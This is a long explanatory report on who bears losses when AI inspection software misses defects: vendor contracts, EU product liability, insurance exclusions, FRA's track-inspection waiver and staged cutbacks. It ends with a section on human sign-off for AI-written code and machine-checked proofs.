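| Updates | Changes at the vendor's discretion | Written notice, and the old version stays available until the firm has tested the new one |
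| Known failures | No duty to report | Prompt notice when the same version misses a serious defect for another customer |
| Records | Access ends soon after the contract | Images, scores and the software version kept for as long as a claim is possible |

A small vendor can't promise to cover much more than its insurance will pay. A $5 million claim against Dynamic Infrastructure would equal five years of its sales at the 2025 level. A $2 million promise backed by an insurance policy is worth more than an unlimited promise from a company that one claim would bankrupt.

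### When the software counts as a defective product

A contract limits what its parties can claim from each other. A driver hurt by a falling beam never accepted the vendor's terms, so the driver can try to sue the vendor directly but may struggle to prove that the vendor trained its model carelessly. Product liability removes that difficulty, because the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the product causes even if the maker took reasonable care.

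The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, including cloud software, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, one day earlier than planned before the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). A detector sold before then remains under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

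A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. Crack detectors seem to be such products. But every detector misses some cracks, so courts will have to decide what miss rate the public should expect. The Purdue inspectors' results in hands-on inspections would be an obvious comparison.

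Calling the tool "decision support" gives a vendor limited protection under the directive. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration by machine operators. A court could reasonably decide that a vendor should have expected automation complacency. The engineer's mistakes don't reduce what the vendor owes the injured person, although national law may let the vendor recover part of the money from the engineer. A contract cannot cap the injured person's claim either.

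Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor fails to do so, the court presumes that the software was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
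- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. In a missed-crack case, the claimant could ask for the vendor's test results and the model's score for the broken weld, and would not have to explain why the score was so low.

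The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It excludes purely financial loss and property used only for professional purposes, so it would not cover damage to a public bridge, the cost of closing it, or an engineering firm's own losses. A family injured by a falling balcony could use the directive, but a claimant like Rhode Island could not. Most claims also expire ten years after the product went on the market, which may be too soon for a crack that grows slowly.

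Engineers can also count as manufacturers, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A firm that builds its own detector could therefore be liable even if it was not careless. So could a firm that retrains a vendor's model on its own photographs, if the change is substantial. A firm that only uses bought software is normally liable for negligence.

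In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive to help people bring claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew it on October 6, 2025, after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree. Someone hurt because an engineer relied carelessly on AI therefore has to prove causation under ordinary national law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that the center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already had a full rulebook.

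US courts have not settled whether software is a product. They have often treated it as a service or as information, to which product liability doesn't apply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app's design to proceed, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. A crack detector is arguably closer to an ordinary product than a chatbot is, but one trial court's early ruling doesn't bind other courts. The economic loss rule would also block many owners' product claims.

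If an American court treated a detector as a product, it could judge the vendor more strictly than the engineer. According to Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025), a manufacturer can defend its design by showing that it matched what was feasible at the time, while an engineer has to show only the care that competent peers would use. If the vendor could have added rusty welds to its training data but did not, and most engineers would have trusted the test results, the vendor could be liable for a missed crack when the engineer was not. If the court treated the detector as a service, the injured person might recover damages from neither.

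### Professional indemnity insurance in 2026

Professional indemnity insurance, often called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance in the United States, covers claims that a firm's professional work was negligent. A policy normally covers claims made during the policy year, even if the firm did the work earlier. If a firm used AI to inspect a bridge in 2025 and accepts an AI exclusion when it renews in 2027, it could therefore lose its cover for the 2025 inspection.

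Most older policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI-related losses by default, an arrangement known as "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers are ending it because one badly configured vision system on a production line can pass a whole run of faulty goods and lead to thousands of claims at once. A crack detector used by many firms could also lead to many claims at once.

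Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer covers 100 engineering firms, each with a 1 percent chance of a $2 million claim in any year. If the firms' mistakes are independent, the insurer expects to pay $2 million a year and has about a 1 in 290 chance of facing five or more claims. If all the firms use the same AI model, and a single flaw in it causes every claim, the average cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $200 million in one year.

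Some of the new exclusions are less relevant to engineers than they seem. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms. Their definition of generative AI includes trained models that create "content or responses", and it isn't clear whether a box drawn around a possible crack would count. In any case, general liability policies for engineering firms usually exclude professional services already.

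The insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is a more serious threat to engineers because it is meant for E&O policies, among others. Its definition of AI plainly includes a crack detector, since it covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions (Jones Day, 2026).

In *AI and Policy Wordings*, Hopkins (2026) presented an absolute exclusion with the same definition to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London. The exclusion applies to losses arising out of the use of AI "by any person or entity", so an insurer could use it to refuse a claim even if the firm's own staff had inspected by hand and only a drone subcontractor had used AI. Using AI only as a second reader could also endanger the firm's cover.

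AI exclusions are spreading, but it is hard to tell how many engineers' policies contain one. Rough Notes, an insurance magazine, lists AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Great American and QBE among the insurers with policy wording that restricts AI claims. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. That figure doesn't cover professional liability policies. Some insurers have begun selling policies specifically for AI. For example, the start-up Armilla offers one with Lloyd's, according to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

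An insurer that does cover AI will ask how the firm uses it. Hopkins suggests asking who will check the output and what their qualifications are, what training users receive, and how contracts divide the risk. A firm that keeps the inspection file described earlier can answer most of these questions from it. Contracts matter to the insurer because, after paying a claim, it can usually take over the firm's right to sue the vendor. Any cap on the vendor's liability that the firm accepted would still apply. A firm that gives inaccurate answers can also lose its cover.

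Discounts for monitoring technology come mainly from builders' risk insurers, which cover damage to structures under construction. Engineering News-Record's *Insurers Offer Discounts for Using Site Monitoring Tech to Reduce Risk* reports lower deductibles and premium credits for some projects that use it. Water damage is one of these insurers' main worries, and a leak shows up within days, so they can soon learn whether sensors reduce claims. Professional indemnity insurers will find it harder to price AI inspection, because a missed crack may not lead to a claim for years.

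### Dividing a $5 million loss

Suppose that an AI inspection misses a crack, the beam breaks, and a court holds the engineering firm liable for the whole $5 million loss. The firm has $2 million of insurance, and its contract with the software vendor caps the vendor's liability at $50,000, roughly a year's license fee. If the vendor breached the contract and owes the full $50,000, it pays 1 percent of the loss, the insurer pays $2 million, and the firm pays the remaining $2.95 million, or 59 percent.

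The table shows how that split would change, in millions of dollars. It excludes deductibles and legal costs and assumes that the firm can pay its share.

| Circumstances | Vendor | Firm's insurer | Firm | Claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.95 | 0 |
| The firm's policy excludes AI | 0.05 | 0 | 4.95 | 0 |
| The vendor's cap is $2 million | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The firm's contract with the owner caps its liability at $2 million | 0.05 | 1.95 | 0 | 3.00 |
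| The court finds the owner 40 percent at fault | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| EU law, injured people, and a court that divides the loss equally between vendor and firm | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

The vendor might pay less than the first row assumes. Under terms like those of Jacobs, it might owe only another analysis, and the firm's share would rise to $3 million. Many professional policies also deduct legal fees from the limit, so a $500,000 defense would leave only $1.5 million for the claimant. If the firm had only $1 million of its own, the remaining $500,000 would go unpaid.

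The cap on the firm's liability in the fourth row applies only to the owner, who agreed to it, so an injured driver could still claim full damages from the firm. In the last row, the injured people could collect the whole $5 million from the vendor if its software was defective, and the vendor would then have to seek the firm's half under national law. If the same crack had only closed a public bridge, the directive would not apply, and the first row would describe the result in Europe too.

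The policy wording matters most to the firm. Losing $2 million of insurance cover hurts it slightly more than raising the vendor's liability cap from $50,000 to $2 million helps it, and reading its own policy is usually easier than renegotiating a vendor's standard terms.

### Who should bear the loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This favors making vendors pay, because a vendor can fix a weakness once for every customer and may hear about missed defects on hundreds of bridges. The Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak made a simpler version of the case in the European Parliament, comparing AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer pays. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a charger, inspection software is used with a licensed professional checking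 it, and the vendor can't control how far the drone flew from the steel or whether a reviewer dismissed a correct flag.

Others would put the loss on the party who chose to rely on the software. They argue that the engineer knows the structure and can refuse to sign, and that a vendor's $50,000 fee doesn't cover the risk of a bridge failure. But the engineer can't examine the model and may have had no chance to negotiate the contract terms. Owners often choose AI to save money on inspections, and those who keep the savings should expect to bear some of the risk.

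In a shared pool, every owner or firm would contribute and the fund would pay for losses regardless of fault. The EU directive lets member states use such schemes when nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. A levy of $10 a year on every bridge in the United States would raise about $6.2 million, enough for one $5 million loss a year. The levy would take nearly 70 years to cover the cost of the new Washington Bridge. A pool also weakens the incentive to find defects, unless contributions depend on the miss rates measured in tests.

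Records from AI inspections make it possible to divide most losses by cause. If the software fails its agreed test, the vendor should pay for defects the software missed. The firm should pay if it dismissed a flag, chose a bad threshold, or used the software on a structure unlike those in the test. The owner should pay if it ignored a report. An injured person shouldn't have to wait while the parties work out who owes what, so the law should let them collect from any party at fault and leave the parties to divide the loss among themselves afterwards.

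Some losses would remain even when the software passed its test and nobody was careless. Under negligence law, the injured person usually bears them. A compensation pool makes the most sense for these losses, and owners should fund it because they save money when software replaces some human inspection.

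## Deciding when human inspections can be cut back

Inspection software saves an owner the most money when it lets people inspect less often, and a regulator usually has to decide whether that is safe. On December 5, 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, let railroads halve some of their visual track inspections if machines also measured the track every month. The machines measure track geometry, meaning the distance between the rails (the gauge) and the rails' height and alignment, and compare the measurements with fixed limits in the federal rules. They do not use AI that learns what a defect looks like. But FRA still had to decide how much human work the machines could replace and when to restore the human inspections. Anyone who wants to use AI to cut inspections will have to decide the same things.

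### How the railroads got the waiver

Federal rules require an inspector to look over busy or fast main track twice a week, usually from a truck that can drive on rails. Railroads have had machines that measure track geometry since the 1970s and can run them as often as they like, so they need permission only to reduce human inspections.

In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began approving test programs in which the largest freight railroads combined machine inspection runs with different amounts of visual inspection. The D.C. Circuit (2019) denied a petition against BNSF Railway's program. In January 2021 FRA gave BNSF a waiver to extend its program to more routes, but in 2022 it refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern and then ended the other programs. Several railroads had never cut their visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their tests provided no evidence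 about going below it. An advisory group met 11 times to seek an agreed rule but gave up in March 2024, according to FRA's (2025) letter granting a later waiver.

FRA also refused to expand BNSF's waiver, and BNSF sued. In *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration* (Smith, 2024), a federal appeals court ordered the agency to expand it. FRA had wanted BNSF to show that a wider waiver would improve safety, but the statute requires only that a waiver be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety".

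Smith did accept FRA's view of what to compare. Since BNSF could run its machines without a waiver, the choice was between machines with full visual inspection and machines with reduced visual inspection. This undercuts the most common argument for such waivers, that the technology catches things human eyes miss, which FRA's administrator, David Fink, makes in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025). That argument supports running the machines, which BNSF could do without reducing visual inspection.

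In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, asked for a waiver covering all its members. FRA granted part of the request and opened the waiver to every railroad, including commuter lines, for five years.

| | Ordinary rule | What AAR asked for | What FRA granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Machine runs | Required only on the fastest track | Monthly | Monthly |
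| Limit on geometry defects per 100 miles tested | None | 4 | 2.0 |
| Limit on severe geometry defects per 100 miles tested | None | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time to deal with a defect the machine finds | Immediately | 72 hours, or 48 if severe | 24 hours, or at once if severe |
| Return to full visual inspection | Does not apply | After two months over a limit | The week after a limit is passed |

Twelve senators had objected in a letter that AAR's proposal would let trains carrying hazardous chemicals run over a known defect for three days (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2025). A witness at a House hearing also criticized the delay, and Norfolk Southern (2025) pointed out in reply that existing rules already allow two days on track where trains may go 220 miles per hour. FRA chose a 24-hour deadline because BNSF had met it under its own waiver and nobody had justified a longer one.

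### How the safeguards work

The federal rules divide track into classes, each with its own maximum speed. Under the waiver, a geometry defect is a measurement bad enough to put the track at least one class lower, and a severe defect puts it at least two classes lower. For example, track where freight trains may go 60 miles per hour has a defect if it is fit only for 40, and a severe defect if it is fit only for 25.

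Every track measurement outside the limits counts as a defect unless a qualified person reviews the data and finds it erroneous. Crossing rails, for example, can produce a false spike in the gauge reading. In a bridge survey, by contrast, a flag has no effect until somebody confirms it. Someone also has to measure each track defect on the ground, and the railroad must repair the spot or slow the trains within 24 hours of the qualified person's review. FRA requires that review to be prompt but sets no deadline for it.

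By the Saturday after a machine run, the railroad calculates its two defect rates. If either is over the limit, the railroad must return to full visual inspection the following week and continue until both rates are within the limits. The railroad also sends FRA a monthly report, which the agency publishes with its own analysis, and must report any derailment on the waiver track within 24 hours. FRA can run its own measuring cars over the same track and compare the results. It can also suspend a railroad's waiver for safety reasons even if the railroad has met every condition.

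FRA prohibits railroads from lowering the speed on a whole line just before the machine passes and then raising it again without making repairs. Slower track has looser limits, so a railroad could otherwise record few defects this way. FRA does encourage railroads to slow trains over a suspect spot until it is repaired.

### What the two limits leave out

Both limits cover only track geometry. If fewer visits allowed cracked joints or washed-out ballast (the stone under the track) to accumulate, neither rate would change until the damage shifted the rails, and the first clear sign might be a derailment. The monthly reports list the defects that inspectors find, but no limit applies to them, and their number is hard to interpret because inspectors who go out half as often may report fewer defects even as the track gets worse.

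The limits are also loose for geometry itself. CSX began using the waiver on July 1, 2026. According to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), a notice from the track workers' union, BMWED, CSX's machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of testing in April, or 0.22 per 100 miles. CSX could have had 534 defects over that mileage, about nine times as many, without losing the waiver. It found one severe defect, and the waiver would have allowed 26.

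Averaging across subdivisions (stretches of line) makes the limits looser still. A railroad proposes how to group its subdivisions, and each group has one pair of rates. CSX put all 40 of its subdivisions into a single group. If they were equally long and 39 stayed at 0.22 defects per 100 miles, the last one would need more than 71 per 100 miles to push the group over the limit. One subdivision could therefore be in very poor condition without bringing back human inspections. FRA advised railroads to consider traffic and tonnage when forming groups but set no maximum size.

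The rates also depend on how often the machines run. CSX's waiver covers 4,516 miles of track, so if the April testing was all on that track, the machines passed over it almost six times. A defect that crews repair after the first pass adds nothing to the count on later passes, but every pass adds miles. If a single monthly run had found the same 60 defects, the rate would have been 1.33 instead of 0.22, much closer to the limit. Frequent runs improve safety by finding defects sooner, but they also give a railroad more room under the limit. The effect could be large at BNSF, which according to Trains' *BNSF rolls out locomotive-based track inspection system* planned to fit sensors to locomotives that pull ordinary trains. A limit on defects per 100 miles of track per month would avoid the problem.

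### How much derailments can reveal

Derailments include the effects of every kind of defect, but they are too rare to give a quick answer. If a stretch of line has λ derailments a year on average and they happen independently, the chance of exactly *k* in one year follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

Suppose, as an invented example, that four derailments a year are normal. Even if nothing changed, six or more would occur in about 21 percent of years, and a regulator who ended the waiver in those years would be reacting to chance. A higher trigger causes fewer false alarms but misses more real deterioration.

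| True average per year | Chance of 6 or more | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | 21% | 5% |
| 6 (half as many again) | 55% | 26% |
| 8 (twice as many) | 81% | 55% |

If derailments doubled from the normal four a year, a trigger of eight a year would still not be reached in nearly half of all years. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent increase, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the regulator would need almost eight years of data, enough time to expect about 31 derailments at the normal rate. The waiver lasts only five years. Pooling data from several railroads would shorten the wait but could hide a problem at one of them.

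Derailments also change for other reasons. The senators noted that the freight derailment rate fell by 18 percent in 2024, while the twice-weekly rule was in force for most railroads. In 2026, the railroads could have credited a drop that size to the machines, and the union could have blamed a rise on the missing inspections. This uncertainty favors the railroads, because they only have to show that a waiver is consistent with safety, and several years of inconclusive numbers may look like success.

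### The union's 26 percent and the railroads' results

The union's best-known figure is that machines can detect only 26 percent of track defects. Its president, Tony Cardwell, explained the basis for it to Congress in *Written Testimony of Tony Cardwell* (Cardwell, 2025). Federal rules list 23 types of defect that inspectors must look for, and six of them, or 26 percent, concern geometry. The figure is therefore a share of defect types and does not measure how many actual defects a machine would find. The union nevertheless says on its website that only people can detect the other 74 percent of "all track related defects".

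The machines' share is smaller when actual defects are counted. BMWED reports that in the data BNSF submitted for the waiver, inspectors found 7,142 defects, including 156 geometry defects, while machines found 719. If the machines found only geometry defects and none that inspectors also found, geometry defects made up only about 11 percent of the total, and machines found 82 percent of them. But inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects and machines found 10, so regular visits seem to matter even for the defects that machines measure best. In the totals, a missing bolt counts the same as a badly widened gauge. Cardwell also argues that the types of defect machines can't detect cause most track-related derailments, which would matter more than any of these percentages.

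Supporters of the waivers can cite an opinion column in The Washington Times (2023), which reported that human inspection found 0.1 problems per 100 miles and automated inspection found 4.54. In CSX's April data, however, inspectors found 252 defects in 56,989 miles, or 0.44 per 100 miles, twice the machines' rate. All of the machines' finds were geometry defects and none of the inspectors' were, so the two methods hardly overlap in what they find.

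The railroads' best evidence comes from Norfolk Southern, which tested about 1,042 miles of track from Norfolk, Virginia, to Portsmouth, Ohio, over 18 months. Machines inspected the track at least three times a month throughout. Human inspectors checked it twice a week for the first three months, once a week for the next three, and twice a month for the final year. Geometry defects fell from 0.11 per 100 miles to 0.04 and then 0.02.

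Because the machines ran at least as often in every phase, this is close to the comparison that Smith endorsed. But no similar stretch of track kept full visual inspection for the whole 18 months, so nobody can tell how far defects would have fallen anyway as crews repaired what the machines kept finding. The defect counts are also small, about 10, 4 and 8 if the machines ran exactly three times a month. And the waiver requires only one machine run a month, a third of what Norfolk Southern did.

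Norfolk Southern also answers the objection that fewer visits would leave other defects unnoticed. FRA's own inspectors collected data during the test, and the visual defects they found declined as the test went on. This is much stronger evidence than a decline in the railroad's own finds, which could have resulted from inspecting less. Norfolk Southern adds that its mandatory inspections found no broken rails in 18 months, while the signal system detected most of the few that occurred. It also reports that the share of defects found at switches and crossings rose from 75 to 89 percent, which it attributes to inspectors having more time for them. The share would also have risen if inspectors were finding fewer defects elsewhere.

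### How quickly defects grow

*Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (Federal Railroad Administration, 2017) measured how often human inspectors and a track geometry machine miss deteriorated track. Inspectors rode over test track in Virginia and Texas and pressed a button at every spot that looked deteriorated. The machine covered the same track, and experienced editors removed its likely false alarms. A consultant then checked the track on the ground. On average, the inspectors missed 57 percent of the deteriorated spots, and the machine with its editors missed 66 percent. The inspectors were better at finding spots that needed maintenance, and the machine was better at finding dangerous geometry. Both might do better in ordinary use, because the inspectors had to stay in the vehicle and the machine sat on a light truck that barely loaded the rails.

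Even when a single inspection has a 57 percent chance of missing a defect, later inspections may catch it. If each visit has a chance *m* of missing a defect, and *n* visits take place before it becomes dangerous, the chance that all of them miss it is *mⁿ*, provided that the visits are independent.

| Time from visible to dangerous | All visits miss it, at two a week | All visits miss it, at one a week |
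|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 32% | 57% |
| 2 weeks | 11% | 32% |
| 4 weeks | 1% | 11% |
| 8 weeks | 0.01% | 1% |

Halving human inspections matters little for a defect that takes two months to become dangerous, but a great deal for one that takes two weeks. Norfolk Southern makes a similar argument about wooden ties, which rot over months or years. For washouts, it relies on the special inspections that federal rules require after storms. Defects that develop within days or weeks in good weather, such as a cracked joint, are harder to cover. A monthly machine run would often come too late for them, even if the machine could detect them.

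The table is too optimistic if every visit misses a defect for the same reason, as happened in Toronto. On February 2, 2026, a commuter train derailed outside Union Station. According to Barrie 360's *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026), the transit agency Metrolinx found that screws on nine consecutive ties were loose, missing or degraded, and that the rail had shifted about 3.5 centimeters. Each plate had two screws instead of the four that a recent standard required. Trains' *Missing track screws led to GO Transit derailment* (2026) reports that "numerous" inspections had not noted the missing screws. Metrolinx found that people can't reliably judge by eye how firmly a screw still holds, so more visual inspections would probably have helped little.

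The Toronto report is good evidence for more frequent machine testing. Metrolinx ran its geometry tests only once a year, and the derailment came before the next one was due. A monthly test might have caught the rail moving, if it moved gradually. The report gives less support to railroads that want to cut back human inspections. *New details about GO train derailment near Union Station* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metrolinx wants stronger inspection and verification. Anyone told to count the screws could have seen that half of them were missing. A camera with software trained to count screws could do this too, and FRA's waiver lets railroads add data from vision systems to their reports.

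After an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, in 2021, the National Transportation Safety Board wrote that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". The Federal Railroad Administration's waiver is a compromise with that view, since a person still examines the track every week.

### The 2026 rollout

Union Pacific began using the waiver on March 29, 2026, on about 2,198 miles of track in ten groups. BNSF's two groups cover about 23,933 miles. It started in the southern part of its network on April 5 and was due to add the north on July 5. CSX started with its single group on July 1 (Leffler, *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*). FRA plans to review the first year's results before considering deeper cuts, but by early December even Union Pacific had used the new waiver for only a little over eight months.

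The union complains that the railroads have not supplied the evidence the waiver requires. It says that Union Pacific and BNSF submitted summaries instead of the underlying measurements, and that Union Pacific's records show the machines did not fully cover any of its groups in the month before the start. FRA's condition requires "all TGMS inspection records" (TGMS is its abbreviation for the measuring systems), and a railroad could argue that this does not mean raw data. The complaint about coverage is more serious, because a baseline is of little use if the machines skipped part of the track. CSX also declined to collect optional data on whether the waiver leads to earlier repairs, fewer injuries or better operations, the benefits that AAR had promised.

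According to the union, CSX officials said that inspectors sent to verify defects the machines had reported could not find a third of them. Some were presumably false alarms. But a machine on a full-size railcar measures the track under load, and a weak tie may let the rails spread under a train and move back before the inspector arrives. Closing such cases as errors without checking the ties would be a mistake.

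In *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, which opposes the cuts, a CSX track inspector says that dispatchers always send the measuring trains down the same tracks, so the machines would never measure two tracks in the inspector's territory. The waiver requires monthly runs on all the main track and sidings it covers, so the railroad would have to measure those two tracks or leave them out of the waiver. But the requirement exempts crossovers and diverging routes, which include parts of the switches, and the inspector says the machines are prone to false readings at switches.

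The Norfolk Southern line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on August 2. Four trains have derailed just west of the city in 2026, two of them after that date, on August 11 and October 23. Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections there and was using the machines only as a supplement (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If so, the line's derailment record is not evidence for or against cutting inspections. FRA therefore requires each railroad to report how much it has actually reduced visual inspections, and will not accept data from track with full visual inspection as proof that fewer inspections are safe.

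In *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, Cardwell (2025) called the waiver narrow, temporary and immediately reversible, but still opposed any cut in inspections. The union now wants Congress to require twice-weekly inspections through a bill called the Secure Tracks Act. An amendment published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee would go further and forbid any waiver whose alternative method can't detect every unsafe condition in the rules. Read literally, it would forbid a waiver for a machine that measures gauge perfectly but can't detect a fallen tree, even if people still looked for fallen trees every week.

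### Cutting back in stages

FRA's design has two features worth copying for other structures and for AI that learns from data. It cuts visits by one step instead of all at once, and it restores them automatically. A regulator or owner could keep both and repair the weaknesses with this procedure:

1. List the kinds of defect the inspection is meant to catch. For each kind, record whether the machine can detect it, how often people miss it and how quickly it becomes dangerous. Keep the present schedule for anything that grows quickly and that the machine can't detect.
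2. Run the machine alongside the full human schedule for long enough to establish a baseline, and record who found each defect first.
3. Choose at random which structures or stretches will have fewer visits, and keep the old schedule on the rest for comparison.
4. Set the limits before the cut, with separate ones for defects that only people can find. Make the groups small enough that one bad stretch can push its group over a limit.
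5. Cut one step, such as from two visits to one, and record the visits that actually take place.
6. Have a second team closely inspect a random sample from both halves and count what the ordinary inspections missed.
7. Restore the full schedule automatically when a result passes a limit, and also when a report is late or incomplete.
8. Cut further only after the comparison supports it, and let the permission expire if nobody renews it.

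The second team's counts of missed defects would give an answer much sooner than waiting for derailments. Suppose 40 missed defects are normal in each round and the limit is 51. If nothing has changed, the count will exceed the limit by chance in about 4 percent of rounds. If missed defects have risen by half, it will exceed the limit in about 86 percent of rounds. The second team has to inspect both halves in the same way, because otherwise the comparison would partly reflect differences in how hard it looked.

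An automatic return to full human inspections works only if the railroad still has enough inspectors, but none of FRA's conditions requires it to keep enough to resume twice-weekly visits the following week. A railroad that had cut those jobs would have to either violate the condition requiring the return or stop trains. Owners should have to show each year that they could restore the full schedule, perhaps by doing so for one unannounced week.

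With learned AI, the detector's threshold and version also have to stay fixed during each stage, and any change should send the program back to the baseline. A railroad can't change the legal limit on gauge, but an owner or vendor can raise a detector's threshold or install a new version, and the number of flags can then fall even if the structure is decaying.

Collecting enough evidence would take much longer for bridges than for track, even where the rules allow fewer visits. Inspectors pass over a busy line about a hundred times a year, but a bridge may have one routine inspection every two years. If the second team found one missed defect for every ten bridges, it would need to inspect 400 bridges to find 40. A state with 8,000 bridges could do that by sampling 5 percent of them. A county with 60 would need more than 13 years, even if the team inspected every bridge every two years, so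 small owners would have to pool their results.

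## Applying sign-off rules to more general AI systems

A crack detector does one task, and an engineer can check its answer at the bridge. AI systems in 2026 also write software, do research and act as agents that take many steps on their own, such as running programs or sending messages, to reach a goal someone has set. The people who are responsible for this work often can't check it the way an engineer checks a flagged weld, so the inspection rules apply only in part.

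### What makes a sign-off worth having

A signature on an inspection report protects the public only under certain conditions. The signer must be competent to judge the work, take part while it can still be changed, and have the power to refuse to sign. The signer should also lose something personally if the signature was careless. The signature must cover a defined piece of work. The signer must hear about errors, or they will never learn which kinds of work deserve more suspicion.

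Bridge inspection itself falls short on the last condition, because an inspector may never hear about a missed crack. It does much better on refusal and personal stake, because an engineer can withhold the seal and can lose a license for using it carelessly.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). The figure comes from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Infobae, citing the same filing, reported that Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

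An engineer who directs AI systems that write code can, on paper, be in responsible charge, which allows an engineer to direct the work of others. The difficulty is the volume, since each engineer now contributes about 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now. If careful reading takes an hour for every 300 lines, checking a day's code takes 15 hours. The engineer has to read faster or leave much of the code to automated tests and AI reviewers, in which case the AI filters what the engineer reads.

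Competence may also fade with disuse. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in depth about how AI was changing their work. Some worried about losing the technical skill they needed to supervise Claude. North Carolina's rule that an engineer must be able to reproduce an output without AI addresses this worry. A software company that followed it would have to show that its staff could still repair a critical system if the model were unavailable.

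An experiment with quiz players suggests that a second AI reviewer can mislead as well as help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on trivia tournaments that paired 23 expert players with AI teammates. On some questions, the players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. When one of the systems backed a team's wrong first answer, the team passed over a correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. When the people and the AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's stated confidence worked about as well as tossing a coin. Trivia isn't engineering, but a programmer may well ignore one AI reviewer's warning about a mistake if another AI reviewer has approved it.

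Code is easier to test and correct than steel. A company can run the same test a thousand times, watch for crashes after a release and restore an earlier version if something breaks. Reviewing most changes after release may therefore be enough for a shopping app, but someone competent has to read the code that controls a train's brakes before release, however long that takes.

### When a computer can check the answer

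Mathematicians can avoid the reviewer's problem by writing proofs in a language such as Lean, where a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the program accepts a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it or whether anyone supervised the writing. The program serves the same purpose as reproduction by a person in North Carolina's guidelines.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or about 880,000 hours of agent work. The proof is correct even though nobody could have been in responsible charge of the work in the engineer's sense, since one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 440 years to watch it all.

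People still have to read the statement that the checker accepted. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof for the case without such a force in November. Anyone who had signed OpenAI's proof as covering both cases would have been wrong, and the checker would not have caught the error because it had checked a different statement. Similarly, a computer can check a proof that a program meets its specification, but a person has to notice if the specification leaves out a safety feature.

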